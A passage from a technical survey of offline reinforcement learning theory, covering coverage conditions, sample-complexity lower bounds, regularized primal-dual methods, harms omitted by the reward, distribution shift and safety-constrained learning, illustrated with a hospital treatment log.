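| Chance of moving from an unreachable condition to Z | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Reward of Z | 1/3 | 1 |
| Value of procedure 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Better procedure | 1 | 2 |

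The log samples the intermediate conditions evenly. In both worlds, one eighth of the sampled patients move to X, three eighths to Z and half to Y, so these totals can't distinguish the worlds. The reward of Z would, but the log has no data on what happens to patients in Z. All-policy coverage doesn't require any, because no policy can reach Z. Every policy has a coefficient of at most 16.

The function class doesn't help either. Every intermediate condition, reachable or not, has the value 0.25 in world 1 and 0.5 in world 2. A class of two functions, one for each world, therefore contains the value function of every policy, and neither function shows which conditions are reachable.

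The learner could still find out by matching records. One transition might show procedure 2 leading to a particular condition, and another might show a patient in that condition moving to X. But there are so many conditions that hardly any appear twice in the data. Foster and colleagues prove that any learner with fewer than about S^(1/3) samples, where S is the number of states, loses a constant fraction of the largest possible return in one of the worlds. S can be arbitrarily large while the coefficient stays at most 16 and F contains only two functions, so no bound on the amount of data needed can depend only on the coefficient, the horizon and log|F|.

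The problem is hard because the log includes surplus data, from conditions that procedure 2 can't lead to. Without those data, the share of patients moving to X would immediately identify the world. Foster and colleagues call this surplus over-coverage. The coverage coefficient only measures whether the data have too little of what a policy visits, so it can't detect over-coverage.

One might object that real logs don't contain unreachable states. A second theorem therefore uses data from a mixture of policies, and the number of samples needed is then at least of order

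min{ S^(1/3)/(log S)², 2^(C/32), 2^(1/(1−γ)) }.

This bound is much less alarming for moderate problems. At γ = 0.9, the last term is only about 1,000, regardless of the number of states.

The example also shows how the stronger conditions help. In world 2, the Bellman update of the world-1 function gives 1/2 to reachable conditions and 1/6 to unreachable ones. A complete class must contain this update, so it either reveals which conditions are reachable or contains a separate function for every possible set of reachable conditions. If it contains all these functions, log|F| grows in proportion to S, and the all-policy guarantee requires correspondingly more data. Xie and Jiang's coverage condition instead bounds P(s′ | s, a)/μ(s′) for every transition, where μ is the data's distribution over states. The log would then have to include patients in Z, and their rewards would identify the world.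 Realizability and all-policy coverage are also enough when transitions are deterministic, because the variance term that biases Bellman-error estimates is then zero.

### Whole trajectories or separate transitions

The first example depends on the log being cut into separate transitions. If the log kept each patient's complete record, a few dozen patients who had procedure 2 would be enough to show whether 25% or 50% of such patients end up in X. Foster and colleagues left open whether complete trajectories help in general.

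Jia and colleagues show that off-policy evaluation can require impractically many trajectories even when the function class F is small and the coverage coefficient is moderate. Their worst case has two actions, two functions in F and a coverage coefficient of order H³ for runs of H steps, but the number of trajectories needed for accurate evaluation grows exponentially in H. All-policy coverage doesn't prevent the problem, because the coefficient in their basic example is bounded for every policy.

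The difficulty comes from states to which every function in F gives the same values. If two such states each appear in the log at most once, the learner has no evidence about whether they behave alike, and in the worst case it can do no better than merge them. The merged process can differ greatly from the real one. In the example, the policy under evaluation permanently leaves a certain pair of states by the third step, but most of the logged data on the pair come from the state where this policy would stay in the pair for one more step. After merging, the policy therefore appears to stay in the pair with probability at least (H − 1)/(H + 2) at every step.

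For H = 20, that is 86% per step, and more than 2% of runs appear to be in the pair at step 20. The log contains the pair at that step at most about once in a million runs. The learner's estimate therefore depends on outcomes it has practically no data on, even though the real policy never gets there. Jia and colleagues call the coefficient of the merged process the aggregated concentrability coefficient. They prove that it governs the worst-case difficulty of evaluation when only realizability is assumed, and that an amount of data proportional to it and to 1/ε⁴ is enough.

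Full trajectories would reveal the answer in this basic example, because they link events several steps apart. Jia and colleagues therefore pad the process by repeating each step K times. At each repeat, the logging policy flips a coin between two actions. One keeps the current state, and the other replaces it with a random draw from the data distribution for that step. With K = 11, only one in 1,024 trajectories keeps the link to the previous state until the next real step. The policy under evaluation always keeps its state, so the padding doesn't affect its value. Patients' records don't normally behave like this, and Jia and colleagues leave open how much trajectories help in less extreme problems.

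Tkachuk and colleagues prove that trajectories can make the difference when the task is to find a good policy. They assume all-policy coverage and a class of linear functions of d features that contains the value function of every policy. The lower bound of Foster and colleagues extends to linear classes, so separate transitions aren't enough here. With trajectories, a log of size

n = C⁴H⁷d⁴/ε², up to constants and logarithms,

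is enough. This doesn't contradict the result on evaluation, which requires F to contain the value function of only one policy.

The choice of action hardly matters in some states. The learner can skip these states by letting the logging policy act in them and adding up the rewards until the next state where the choice matters. The remaining problem is approximately a linear decision process, so regression works. Skipping requires whole trajectories because the learner must follow each patient across the skipped states. The right states to skip are unknown, so the learner considers every possible skipping rule. It discards the rules that leave its value estimates too uncertain on the logged data, then picks the remaining rule with the highest predicted return. Picking the highest prediction is optimistic, and it is safe only because the data cover every policy.

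The result is far from practical. With C = 10, H = 10, d = 5 and an error of one tenth of the largest possible return, the formula requires more than 60 trillion trajectories. Nobody knows an efficient way to carry out the computation. The proof also assumes a single logging policy, but a hospital's records usually come from many doctors with different habits.

### Learning a density ratio as well as a value function

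All these results so far assume that the data cover every policy. Zhan and colleagues were the first to show that single-policy coverage can be enough with realizability conditions on just two functions. One is a value function v. The other is the density ratio

w(s, a) = d^π(s, a)/d^D(s, a),

whose largest value is the coverage coefficient. For always giving B in the hospital example, w is 10 on B and zero on the other treatments.

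Their method, PRO-RL, starts from the fact that we can search over occupancies instead of policies. A function d ≥ 0 is the occupancy of some policy if and only if it satisfies a balance condition in every state:

d(s) = (1 − γ)μ₀(s) + γ Σ_{s′,a′} P(s | s′, a′) d(s′, a′).

Here μ₀ is the distribution of starting states. The condition requires the weight on a state to equal the weight that flows into it, and the best policy has the occupancy with the highest average reward. PRO-RL gives each state a multiplier v(s), which acts as a price for violating its balance condition, and replaces d by w · d^D. The objective becomes

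L(v, w) = (1 − γ)E_{μ₀}[v(s)] + E_{d^D}[ w(s, a)(r + γv(s′) − v(s)) ] − α E_{d^D}[ f(w(s, a)) ].

The last term is a regularizer, with a strongly convex function f such as f(w) = w²/2 and a weight α. The algorithm has three steps:

1. Estimate each average in L from the log and a sample of starting states.
2. Find the w in a class W that makes L largest when the v in a class V is chosen to make L as small as possible.
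3. In each state, multiply the logging policy's action probabilities by w and rescale them to sum to one.

The method is called primal-dual because w describes the solution and v contains the Lagrange multipliers on its constraints. The next state appears in L only through v(s′), without a square, so a single logged next state gives an unbiased estimate. PRO-RL therefore avoids the variance problem that led to the completeness assumption.

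The density-ratio condition is still restrictive, because the ratio depends on the log as well as on the policy. If the hospital's treatments had been evenly spread, w for always B would be 22 instead of 10. In the example of Foster and colleagues, the ratio for procedure 2 is positive only on reachable conditions. W would need a function for every possible set of reachable conditions, and the bound would again depend on the number of states through the size of W.

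### Why the method needs regularization

Zhan and colleagues give an example of failure without the last term, even with infinite data. Treatments L and R can both lead to a full recovery, with a value of 1. L leads to condition B, where the log shows what to do. R leads to condition C, where only one of two follow-ups works and the log contains neither, so a careful doctor would choose L.

Suppose V contains only the true optimal value function, which is 1 in every state. W contains the correct ratio for choosing L and a false one that puts its weight on R and then on B, although R doesn't lead to B. The false ratio violates the balance condition, but v has the same value in B and C, so the violation doesn't change L(v, w). The two ratios therefore tie, and the algorithm may choose R.

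With f(w) = w²/2, the regularizer for a policy's ratio is α/2 times E_{d^D}[(d^π/d^D)²], the averaged coverage coefficient from the first section. The regularizer is infinite for any policy that enters C. In the hospital example, it is 1.25α/2 for always A and 10α/2 for always B, so A has the better regularized objective value of the two once α exceeds about 0.011. Strong convexity also makes the best w unique and guarantees that any w with a nearly optimal objective value is close to it.

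That second step requires more data. Sampling error in L shrinks as 1/√n, but the distance between the learned and the best w is bounded only by √(error/α). The loss against the regularized optimum therefore shrinks as n^(−1/4), so reaching a loss of ε takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ samples. Getting within ε of the true optimum also requires shrinking α in proportion to ε, which raises the number of samples to 1/ε⁶.

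Zhan and colleagues scale returns to lie between 0 and 1. At ε = 0.1, 1/ε⁶ is a million, compared with a hundred for the usual 1/ε², before constants. Halving ε multiplies the bound by 64 instead of 4. For the quadratic regularizer, the bound also contains the sixth power of the coverage coefficient and of 1/(1 − γ), so with a coefficient of 10 and γ = 0.9, the million becomes 10¹⁸. This is an upper bound, so the algorithm may need less data, but nobody could rely on the guarantee at that size.

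The basic 1/ε⁶ result also requires the data to cover both the regularized and the true optimum. A variant removes this requirement by capping w at a user-chosen level B_w. The learner then competes with the best policy whose coefficient is at most B_w, provided that the log is the occupancy of a logging policy and that V and W contain the solution of the capped problem.

### Knowing the optimal value function is not enough

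PRO-RL needs a class of density ratios, while many practical methods learn only an estimate of Q*, the optimal policy's value function. Liu and colleagues settled an open question by proving that Q*-realizability and Bellman completeness are not sufficient for such methods under single-policy coverage.

Their example resembles the choice between L and R, except that the log covers the unique optimal policy. Two first treatments, u and v, succeed with probabilities 1/2 and 1/2 + Δ, and nobody knows which is which. The better one leads through a large group of intermediate states to condition B, and the other leads through them to condition A. The logged follow-up, z, has a reward of 1 in B and 0 in A. In A, one of two untried follow-ups would have a reward of 1 and the other a reward of −2. The doctors in the log chose u and v equally often and always followed up with z, so the optimal policy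 has a coefficient of at most 2.

With the right follow-up, A is worth as much as B. According to Q*, the wrong first treatment therefore costs only Δ. But that value assumes a follow-up that the learner can't identify. A learner that sticks to z and guesses between u and v loses about 1/2 on average. To do better, it must either detect the difference Δ in immediate success, which takes about 1/Δ² samples, or match intermediate states across records, which takes about √S. The full lower bound is of order

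(1/ε) · min{ √S, 1/Δ² }.

A weaker version of the bound holds when the data consist of trajectories. Its minimum also includes 2^H, and it is divided by a polynomial in H. For Δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, the first bound is about 100,000 transitions, ignoring constants, if S is at least 100 million. In simpler problems, confusing two actions whose values differ by 0.01 would reduce the value by only 0.01.

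This is consistent with the single-policy guarantee of Xie, Cheng and colleagues, because their function class contains every policy's value function, which lets the learner compute a lower bound for each policy. A class that contains only candidates for Q* doesn't allow this. Many Q*-based methods instead find the candidate with the lowest optimal value and act on it as if it were true. Suppose two candidates fit the data. In one, treatment x is worth 1 and y is worth 0, and in the other the values are reversed. Treatment z is worth 0.99 in both. Acting on either candidate means choosing x or y, which loses 1 if the other candidate is true, while choosing z loses only 0.01 in either case.

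The algorithm of Liu and colleagues searches for the policy, or mixture of policies, with the smallest worst-case loss over all environments consistent with the remaining candidates. An environment counts for less if its own optimal policy would visit states and actions where the candidates contradict that environment. The analysis splits the loss into an estimation error and the difficulty of making a safe decision under the remaining uncertainty. Learning is possible under two conditions, one controlling each part.

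Any of three conditions controls the decision part:

- **A value gap.** In every state, the best action is better than the second best by at least Δ.
- **Curvature.** With continuous actions, value falls off fast enough as the action moves away from the best one.
- **Regularization.** The objective includes a penalty for departing from a reference policy.

The estimation part needs Bellman completeness, a realizable density ratio, or low Bellman rank. Low Bellman rank means that average Bellman errors factor into short vectors, one for the policy and one for the function. This option requires a matching coverage condition and an unusual kind of log, in which each record contains two independent transitions from the same randomly drawn policy. The other two options work with ordinary transitions. Earlier work had established two of the nine combinations, both with density ratios.

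The extra conditions also improve the rate. Chen and Jiang's 2022 method used a value gap, but for a comparable guarantee it needed either to know the gap or to interact further with the environment. Liu and colleagues' method needs neither to achieve a bound that depends on the true gap. If the user tunes the algorithm to the gap Δ, the data requirement is proportional to 1/(Δ²ε²). For the hospital's gap of 0.05 between B and A, that is 40,000 at ε = 0.1, compared with a million for PRO-RL, ignoring constants. The advantage disappears at a gap of 0.01, and a single state with two equally good actions makes the gap zero.

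For regularized problems, Uehara and colleagues proved a sample requirement of 1/ε⁴ in 2023. Liu and colleagues reduce it to 1/ε², which lowers it from 10,000 to 100 at ε = 0.1. But the new bound is for the regularized return, which includes the penalty for departing from the reference policy, while the older one was for the ordinary return. The same analysis gives the first guarantee for CQL beyond problems with few states, assuming regularization and completeness.

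## Does single-policy coverage make the learned policy safe?

Single-policy coverage does not by itself make the learned policy safe, because a policy can meet the single-policy guarantee and still do serious harm. The guarantee limits how far the learned policy's expected return can fall below that of a covered comparator. Return here means the reward recorded in the log, averaged over all patients, in the environment that produced the log.

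### Harms that the reward leaves out

Suppose treatment B causes a fatal reaction in 2% of patients and treatment A in 0.1%. The hospital scores a cure as 1 and everything else as 0, so a death counts the same as a patient who stays ill. B still has the highest cure rate, so a pessimistic learner with a long enough log will choose it. For every 10,000 patients who receive B instead of A, 500 more recover and 190 more die of a reaction. These deaths don't violate the guarantee, which only concerns cures.

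More data of the same kind won't help. By the time the learner switches to B, at about 5,100 records, the log contains 510 patients on B. About ten of them will have died of the reaction, but the reward records those deaths only as failures to recover. Pessimism doesn't protect against this omission because the harm doesn't show up as uncertainty. Steier describes a similar problem when the function class doesn't contain the true value function. The learner can then fit a wrong function confidently, and pessimism gives no protection for the same reason.

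The comparator may also be dangerous. Always giving A has a coefficient of 1.25 whatever A does to patients. If every covered policy is harmful, the learned policy can be nearly as good as the best of them and still be harmful. A safe comparator doesn't make the learned policy safe either, since the two can be different policies. The hospital could choose always giving A as its comparator, and the learned policy could still give B.

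Putting the harm into the reward doesn't solve the problem, because a few hundred patients contain little information about an event that happens to one in a thousand. Suppose the hospital scores a death as −100. The range of rewards grows from 1 to 101, which raises the Hoeffding penalty from 0.062 to 6.2 for A and from 0.174 to 17.6 for B. A's lower bound is then about −5.5 even if nobody on A has died, so the hospital can't rule out that A does far more harm than good. Bringing A's penalty down to 0.1 would take about 3.1 million patients on A. Penalties based on variance, such as Bernstein's, are smaller for rare events, but no method can avoid the lack of information in so small a sample.

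### How many records it takes to rule out a rare harm

We can calculate the limit directly. If a treatment causes an adverse event with probability p, then n independent patients show no event with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit on the event rate is the p at which this probability falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The table assumes that the hospital's log contains no adverse events. The last column divides the 5% chance of error among the 22 treatments, so the chance that any of the 22 limits is wrong is at most 5%. The hospital needs these stricter limits if it chooses a treatment after looking at the data.

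| Treatment | Records, all event-free | 95% upper limit for this treatment alone | Upper limit when all 22 must hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800 | 0.37% | 0.76% |
| B | 100 | 2.95% | 5.9% |
| One rare treatment | 5 | 45% | 70% |

It takes 299 event-free records to show that a treatment's event rate is below 1%, and 2,995 to show that it is below 0.1%. If the records include one event, it takes 473 to show that the rate is below 1%.

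The hospital's 100 records on B are enough to show, with 95% confidence, that B cures more than 62% of patients and so is better than a treatment that cures half. The same records are compatible with a fatal reaction in almost 3% of patients. If the true rate is 2%, there is a 13% chance that none of the 100 patients has a reaction. The cure rates differ by many percentage points, whereas an unacceptable death rate may be a fraction of one point.

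Coverage does give some information about harm. Let h(s, a) be the probability that action a causes harm in state s. As with the squared errors in the first section,

E_{d^π}[h] ≤ C_π · E_{d^D}[h].

With no events in 1,000 records, the event rate over the whole log is at most 0.30%. Multiplying this limit by the coefficients gives limits of 0.37% for A, 3.0% for B and 60% for a rare treatment, which are close to those from the direct calculation.

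However, this inequality uses the coefficient of the policy that the hospital will use, and single-policy coverage bounds only the comparator's coefficient. That is enough for return if the learner is pessimistic, because it then has a valid lower bound on the return of whatever policy it picks. It has no such bound on a harm that the reward omits, so limiting that harm requires data that also cover the learned policy.

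### Who should produce the log?

Collecting data that cover every policy requires taking the dangerous actions too. To show that each of its 22 treatments has an event rate below 1%, the hospital would have to give each one to at least 299 patients, or 6,578 patients in total. If one of the rare treatments kills one patient in ten, about 30 of the 299 patients who receive it would die.

A broad log is useful because it shows what happens when somebody acts differently. Van Remmerden and colleagues point out that a conservative learner gives low values to all actions with little data, so on a narrow log it can't tell a bad action from an untried one. Their random schedules supplied the missing comparisons, and they could try these schedules without risking injury because the machine shop was simulated. The advantage of random data also shrank or reversed when they broke the link between the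 reward and the true objective.

Collecting a log from careful operators harms far fewer people, but the log contains few failures and few recoveries. Che gives the example of autonomous driving, where data from human drivers cover only what those drivers demonstrated. If they rarely skid, the log has little information about how to get out of a skid. A learned policy that makes a small steering error may then reach a state that the log doesn't show how to recover from. Careful operators also step in before things go wrong, so a risky manoeuvre can look harmless in the log because a supervisor braked in time. That supervisor may not be there after deployment.

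One option is to use a simulator, which can generate thousands of crashes without hurting anyone. It is only useful if it models dangerous situations accurately, which are the ones with the least real data to check it against.

Another option is to explore a little in the real environment. Jiang and Xie note that operators of one-step decision systems often add a small amount of uniform exploration so that the logs will be useful later. If the hospital gave 5% of its patients a treatment picked at random from all 22, no coefficient would exceed 440, but collecting 299 records on every treatment would take about 130,000 patients. If the hospital explored only B, giving that treatment to 5% of patients, about 6,000 patients would be enough.

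Exploration also lets the hospital stop using B after the first fatal reaction. If it learns each patient's outcome before treating the next, at most one patient dies from a reaction to B during the trial. If the true rate of fatal reactions is 2%, the chance of treating 299 patients with B without a death is only about 0.2%. Exploration works less well for sequences of decisions. If the operators depart from normal practice 5% of the time at each step, five departures in a row occur in about three runs out of ten million, so the log covers only policies that stay close to normal practice.

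### Safe behaviour from wrong rewards

Some evidence suggests that pessimism makes learned policies safer than the return guarantee implies. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Li, Misra and colleagues trained about 16,000 agents, many of them on deliberately wrong rewards. They replaced every reward in a dataset with zero, a random number between 0 and 1, or the negative of the true reward. They compared five algorithms, including PSPI, CQL and ATAC. ATAC is a neural-network method with a theoretical guarantee of pessimism.

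Fifteen of the datasets came from three simulated robots learning to run. Two, a one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker, can fall, which ends the run. The third, the half-cheetah, always runs for the full 1,000 steps. The table gives ATAC's average scores under the true reward, on a scale where an expert scores about 100.

| Data | Logged runs | Trained on true reward | Zero | Random | Negated |
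|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, one moderately good policy | 44.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Walker, one moderately good policy | 62.0 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| Hopper, many policies | 15.0 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Half-cheetah, moderate and expert policies | 64.4 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

In the first row, agents trained on the wrong rewards did slightly better than those trained on the true one. The logged hopper stayed up for 457 steps on average, while the agents trained on wrong rewards stayed up for more than 997. With the negated reward, an ordinary learner would do best by falling over immediately, because every step spent upright and moving forward lowers its total reward.

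Li and colleagues attribute the result to a "survival instinct", their term for the tendency of pessimistic learners to stay within the data over the long term. They prove that, under single-policy coverage and some regularity conditions, a sufficiently pessimistic learner approximately solves the problem of maximizing the logged reward, whether or not that reward is correct, while never visiting a state-action pair that has zero probability under the data distribution. This holds because such a learner does well under every reward function that agrees with the logged one on the data. One of these functions subtracts a very large penalty for each visit outside the data, and a policy can do well under that function only if it almost never leaves the data.

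Staying within the data is useful when the data have a property called positive bias, meaning that every policy that nearly solves the constrained problem also does well under the true reward. One source of positive bias is the length of the logged runs. In one grid-world example, runs that touched lava stopped early, while runs that reached the goal could stay there indefinitely. The pessimistic learner assigned the lowest value to anything after the end of a short run, so it avoided the lava and went to the goal under all three wrong rewards. An imitator trained on the same data failed.

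The safety theorem has the same structure. If the data contain only safe states, and some safe policy can stay within them, then with high probability the learned policy visits only safe states. The data collectors need not have acted safely, because the user can delete the unsafe states afterwards.

The table also shows how much the results depend on the log. In the third row, the hopper trained on negated rewards stayed up for about 910 steps, compared with 197 in the logged runs, but it scored less than half as much as the hopper trained on the true reward. Data from many policies contain many ways of staying upright, and a wrong reward can favour a poor one. The half-cheetah can't fall, so the length of its runs doesn't indicate their quality, and all three wrong rewards led to lower scores than those of the logged runs. Broad data therefore make the learner more dependent on a correct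 reward, which strengthens the case for careful operators when nobody trusts the reward.

The hospital's log illustrates the difference between a small log and a narrow one. With rewards of zero, the pessimistic learner picks A because A has the smallest penalty. It also picks A if the hospital negates the rewards, which gives the highest reward to the treatment that cures the fewest people. But with 20,000 patients in the same proportions and observed cure rates equal to the true ones, the learner trained on negated rewards picks a rare treatment that cures half of its patients. The small log protected patients only because the learner was very uncertain about the rare treatments. A log with no patients on those treatments would have kept protecting patients as it grew.

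Several details of the experiments weaken the practical conclusion. Before training on wrong rewards, Li and colleagues deleted the transitions in which the hopper or walker fell. Otherwise a robot could have stayed within the data by falling. To check the effect of the deletion, they also trained on the true reward with the falls deleted. For the hopper data from random behaviour, deleting the falls was enough to raise ATAC's average run from 79 steps to 567, so the wrong rewards don't fully explain the long runs on that data. For the hopper data in the first row, the deletion made little difference.

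The deletion also makes the failures harder to interpret. On the walker data in the second row, CQL scored 81.4 with the true reward and 2.0 with zero rewards, but after the falls were deleted it scored only 2.1 even with the true reward. The researchers also tuned the strength of pessimism separately for each dataset and each wrong reward, using scores under the true reward, which a user with only the wrong reward couldn't compute.

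They tested safety more directly on 16 datasets of simulated robots and cars moving around hazards. They deleted every transition that incurred a safety cost and trained on the rest with the true reward. ATAC exceeded the benchmark's cost limit on 7 of the 16 tasks and PSPI on 10. The best specialized safe-learning method for each task, which used all the data and the cost labels, exceeded it on 9. However, ATAC's worst violation was almost six times the limit, compared with about 2.5 times for the specialized methods. Filtering the data was competitive with specialized methods, but neither approach was reliably safe.

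Shin, Dragan and Brown had already found that another offline method could learn well from zero or random rewards on the running tasks, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. Results from language models look similar but may have a different cause. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that some models improved with random rewards on tasks that suited them, although correct rewards consistently worked best. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), two checkpoints trained on the same recorded answers and random rewards had different gains, so a bias in the data can't explain the difference.

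The bias in a log can also work against what the user wants. Suppose a hospital's records end when a patient goes home, and nobody records the discharge as a lasting good outcome. The longest records then belong to the patients who stay ill, and a learner that tries to stay within the data may learn to keep patients in hospital. Li and colleagues warn that in such cases even the correct reward may not lead to the right behaviour. They add that social biases in a log may be hard to remove by changing the reward labels, because the survival instinct makes the learner less sensitive to them.

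### When the environment changes after logging

Confidence intervals describe the environment that produced the log. Suppose the hospital has 100,000 records in the usual proportions. The pessimistic learner chooses B, and the guarantee limits its shortfall against A to about 0.012. If the disease then becomes resistant to B, and B's cure rate falls from 0.75 to 0.45, the actual shortfall is 0.25. More records from before the change would only narrow the interval around the old rate. The learned policy might cause the change itself, since giving B to every patient selects for resistance more strongly than giving it to one in ten.

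Small changes can add up over many steps. Suppose that, for every state and action, the old and new transition probabilities disagree on at most a share ξ of the total probability. The return of any policy can then change by up to

γ ξ V_max / (1 − γ).

For γ = 0.9, returns of at most 10 and ξ = 0.01, that is 0.9. The learned policy's return can fall by this much while the comparator's rises by the same amount, so the guarantee weakens by up to 1.8, however long the log is.

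Zhang and Sinclair (2026), in *Offline-Online Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture MDPs*, study how much data logged before an environment changed can help a learner that also experiments in the new one. They measure coverage by how much the data vary in the direction where they vary least. When coverage is weak, the old data help only if the change in the environment is small relative to the coverage. Combining old and new data without accounting for the change can bias the learner enough that its total loss grows in proportion to the number of trials.

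Their algorithm keeps one estimate based only on new data and another based on both old and new data, and uses whichever is more reliable. In the worst case, its guarantee matches that of learning from new data alone. They also argue against pessimism in the offline phase, because the best policy in the old environment may differ greatly from the best one in the new environment. But the algorithm needs a known limit on how much the environment has changed, and the new data have to come from real trials. A purely offline learner can't fall back on new data. Some offline methods instead plan for the worst environment within a chosen distance of the logged one, but the user typically has to supply that distance too.

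### When an opponent responds

An opponent can change the environment deliberately. Consider a network defender who chooses between two settings and an attacker who chooses between two attacks. The table shows the defender's score, which the attacker wants to keep low. The numbers come from Cui and Du (2022), in *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?*

| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 |
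|---|---|---|
| Setting 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Setting 2 | 0 or 1 | 0.75 |

The log contains the three known combinations equally often and never the fourth. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by switching alone. The equilibrium is setting 1 against attack 1 if the missing score is 0, and setting 2 against attack 2 if it is 1. The log covers the equilibrium in both cases, with a coefficient of 3, but we can't tell from it which case is real.

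Cui and Du measure how far a pair of strategies is from equilibrium by adding up what each player could gain by switching to its best response. For any pair of strategies the learner might output, this gap is at least 0.25 in one of the two games, however long the log is. A pessimistic defender can still guarantee itself at least 0.25 against either attack by assuming that the missing score is 0 and choosing setting 1. But if the missing score is 1, setting 2 would have earned at least 0.75.

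Finding an equilibrium requires data that cover each player's equilibrium strategy against everything the other player might do, a condition Cui and Du call unilateral concentration. They show that learning can be impossible if the data omit even one of these deviations, and that a method with separate pessimistic estimates for the two players succeeds when the data cover them all. The method's gap from equilibrium shrinks as 1/√n. If each player chooses once from 22 actions and the equilibrium involves no randomization, the data must include 43 of the 484 combinations, compared with one for single-policy coverage. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Offline Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2022) uses a slightly weaker version of the coverage coefficient, which may reduce the amount of data needed.

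Keeping the learned policy close to the log doesn't solve this problem. *Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) penalizes joint actions that are rare in the data, which discourages the learned agents from straying but doesn't constrain an outside attacker. Unilateral coverage is also hard to obtain from ordinary operation, because it requires records of the equilibrium defence under every kind of attack, and no such records exist if the defence has never been used.

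## How do offline methods that enforce safety limits depend on coverage?

If the hospital records fatal reactions separately from cures, it can set a limit on them instead of hoping that the reward accounts for them. Each state-action pair then has a cost c(s, a) as well as a reward, and the learner solves

maximize J_r(π) over π in Π, subject to J_c(π) ≤ τ.

J_r(π) is the expected return, J_c(π) is the expected cumulative cost, and τ is the limit. Theorists call this a constrained Markov decision process. In the hospital's problem, the cost is 1 for a fatal reaction and 0 otherwise, so J_c(π) is the rate of fatal reactions under π.

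### Bounds in opposite directions

Pessimism means subtracting a penalty from the reward estimate but adding one to the cost estimate. Suppose the safety limit is a 1% death rate, and the data include only five patients who received a rare treatment that kills one patient in ten. There is a 59% chance that none of the five dies, in which case the estimated death rate is zero and a learner that uses plain estimates would allow the treatment. Subtracting a penalty from the cost estimate would be even worse, because the treatments with the least data would look the safest.

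A cautious learner therefore computes a lower bound L_r(π) on each policy's return and an upper bound U_c(π) on its cost. It discards every policy whose U_c exceeds τ and chooses the highest L_r among the rest. If the cost bounds are valid for all policies at once, the chosen policy π̂ satisfies

J_c(π̂) ≤ U_c(π̂) ≤ τ.

This argument doesn't use a coverage coefficient. Any policy whose upper bound is within the limit is safe with high probability, whether or not the data cover it. If the data contain little information about a policy, its upper bound is usually high, and the learner discards it.

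Coverage decides whether any useful policy passes. Suppose every cost estimate is within b_c(π) of the true cost and U_c is the estimate plus b_c. A comparator is then certain to pass if

J_c(π_cp) + 2b_c(π_cp) ≤ τ.

If the comparator passes, the usual argument for reward applies, and Jiang and Xie explain that the learner then loses only as much as it underestimates the comparator. Since b_c shrinks in proportion to √(C_π/n), the amount of data needed to certify the comparator grows with C_π/(τ − J_c(π))². For the same coverage, a policy therefore takes less data to certify the further its cost is below the limit. If its cost is exactly at the limit, it can't pass while any uncertainty about that cost remains, however good the coverage.

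If none of the hospital's 1,000 patients had a fatal reaction, the joint upper limits from the previous section apply: 0.76% for A, 5.9% for B and 70% for a rare treatment. With a safety limit of 1%, only A passes. With a safety limit of 0.5%, nothing passes. The hospital would need 1,215 patients on A, with no fatal reactions, for A to pass. An untried treatment has an upper limit of 100%, so it never passes. The learner must be able to return no policy, since a learner that always returns one will sometimes have to break the safety limit.

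### When the cost bound is wrong

When there are many states, the learner can compute U_c(π) by taking the highest cost for π predicted by any cost function that fits the data. This is valid only if the class of candidate cost functions contains the true cost function of every policy the learner might consider. Che notes that bias can accumulate when the class can't represent the value function of each policy that comes up during learning.

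In the dose example from the first section, the straight-line assumption can hide harm at the untried dose 1. If that dose harms one patient in ten, the upper bound on its harm rate still falls towards zero as the log grows. Without the assumption, the bound would stay at 100%.

The confidence widths also have to hold for all policies at once. If the hospital used the 95% limits for single treatments, the chance that at least one of the 22 limits is too low could reach 68%. A treatment whose limit is too low is also more likely to pass, so the errors wouldn't cancel out. Deep-learning methods usually have no known confidence level for cost or reward.

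### A fixed penalty for excess cost

Wei, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarially Trained Weighted Actor-Critic for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, put the two kinds of pessimism into an algorithm called WSAC. An actor-critic method alternates between critics, which estimate the current policy's value, and an actor, which improves the policy. WSAC has one critic for reward and another for cost. Both compare the policy π with the logged actions:

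L(π, f) = E_{d^D}[ f(s, π) − f(s, a) ].

When f is π's true value function, L is the policy's gain over the logging policy, on a scale where both are averages per step. To keep the critics consistent with the data, WSAC also uses a weighted Bellman error:

E(π, f) = max over w ∈ W of | E_{d^D}[ w(s, a)(f − T^π f)(s, a) ] |,

where W is a class of density ratios. In each round the algorithm does the following:

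1. The reward critic chooses the function that minimizes L(π, f) + βE(π, f), which makes the policy's gain in reward look small.
2. The cost critic chooses the function that maximizes λL(π, f) − βE(π, f), which makes the policy's extra cost look large.
3. The actor shifts probability towards actions with a high value of f_r(s, a) − λ max{0, f_c(s, a) − f_c(s, π_ref)}, where π_ref is a reference policy.

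After the last round, WSAC outputs a uniform mixture of all the policies it has produced. Wei and colleagues describe the method as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits first and the others respond. Here the policy commits first, and the two critics respond in the way that makes it look worst.

With infinite data and the logging policy π_D as the reference, a short argument shows why this works. The logging policy's gain over itself is zero under every function, so the best worst-case score can't be negative. The true value functions have no Bellman error and are among the critics' options, so the real score is at least as good as the worst case. The learned policy therefore satisfies

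J_r(π̂) − J_r(π_D) ≥ λ · max{0, J_c(π̂) − J_c(π_D)}.

The learned policy earns at least as much reward as the logging policy. If its cost is higher than the logging policy's, its reward is also higher, by at least λ times the difference in cost.

For a log of n transitions, let C be a bound on √E_{d^D}[w²] for every ratio in W. For a policy's own ratio, this quantity is the square root of the averaged coverage coefficient from the first section. It is about 1.1 for always A and 3.2 for always B. Wei and colleagues prove that, with high probability,

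J_r(π_ref) − J_r(π̂) ≲ V_max C √( log(|F||Π||W|/δ) / n ) + optimization error,

and J_c(π̂) − J_c(π_ref) has the same bound plus V_max/λ. Both bounds also contain a smaller term that shrinks as 1/n. Apart from the λ term and the optimization error, halving either bound takes about four times as much data.

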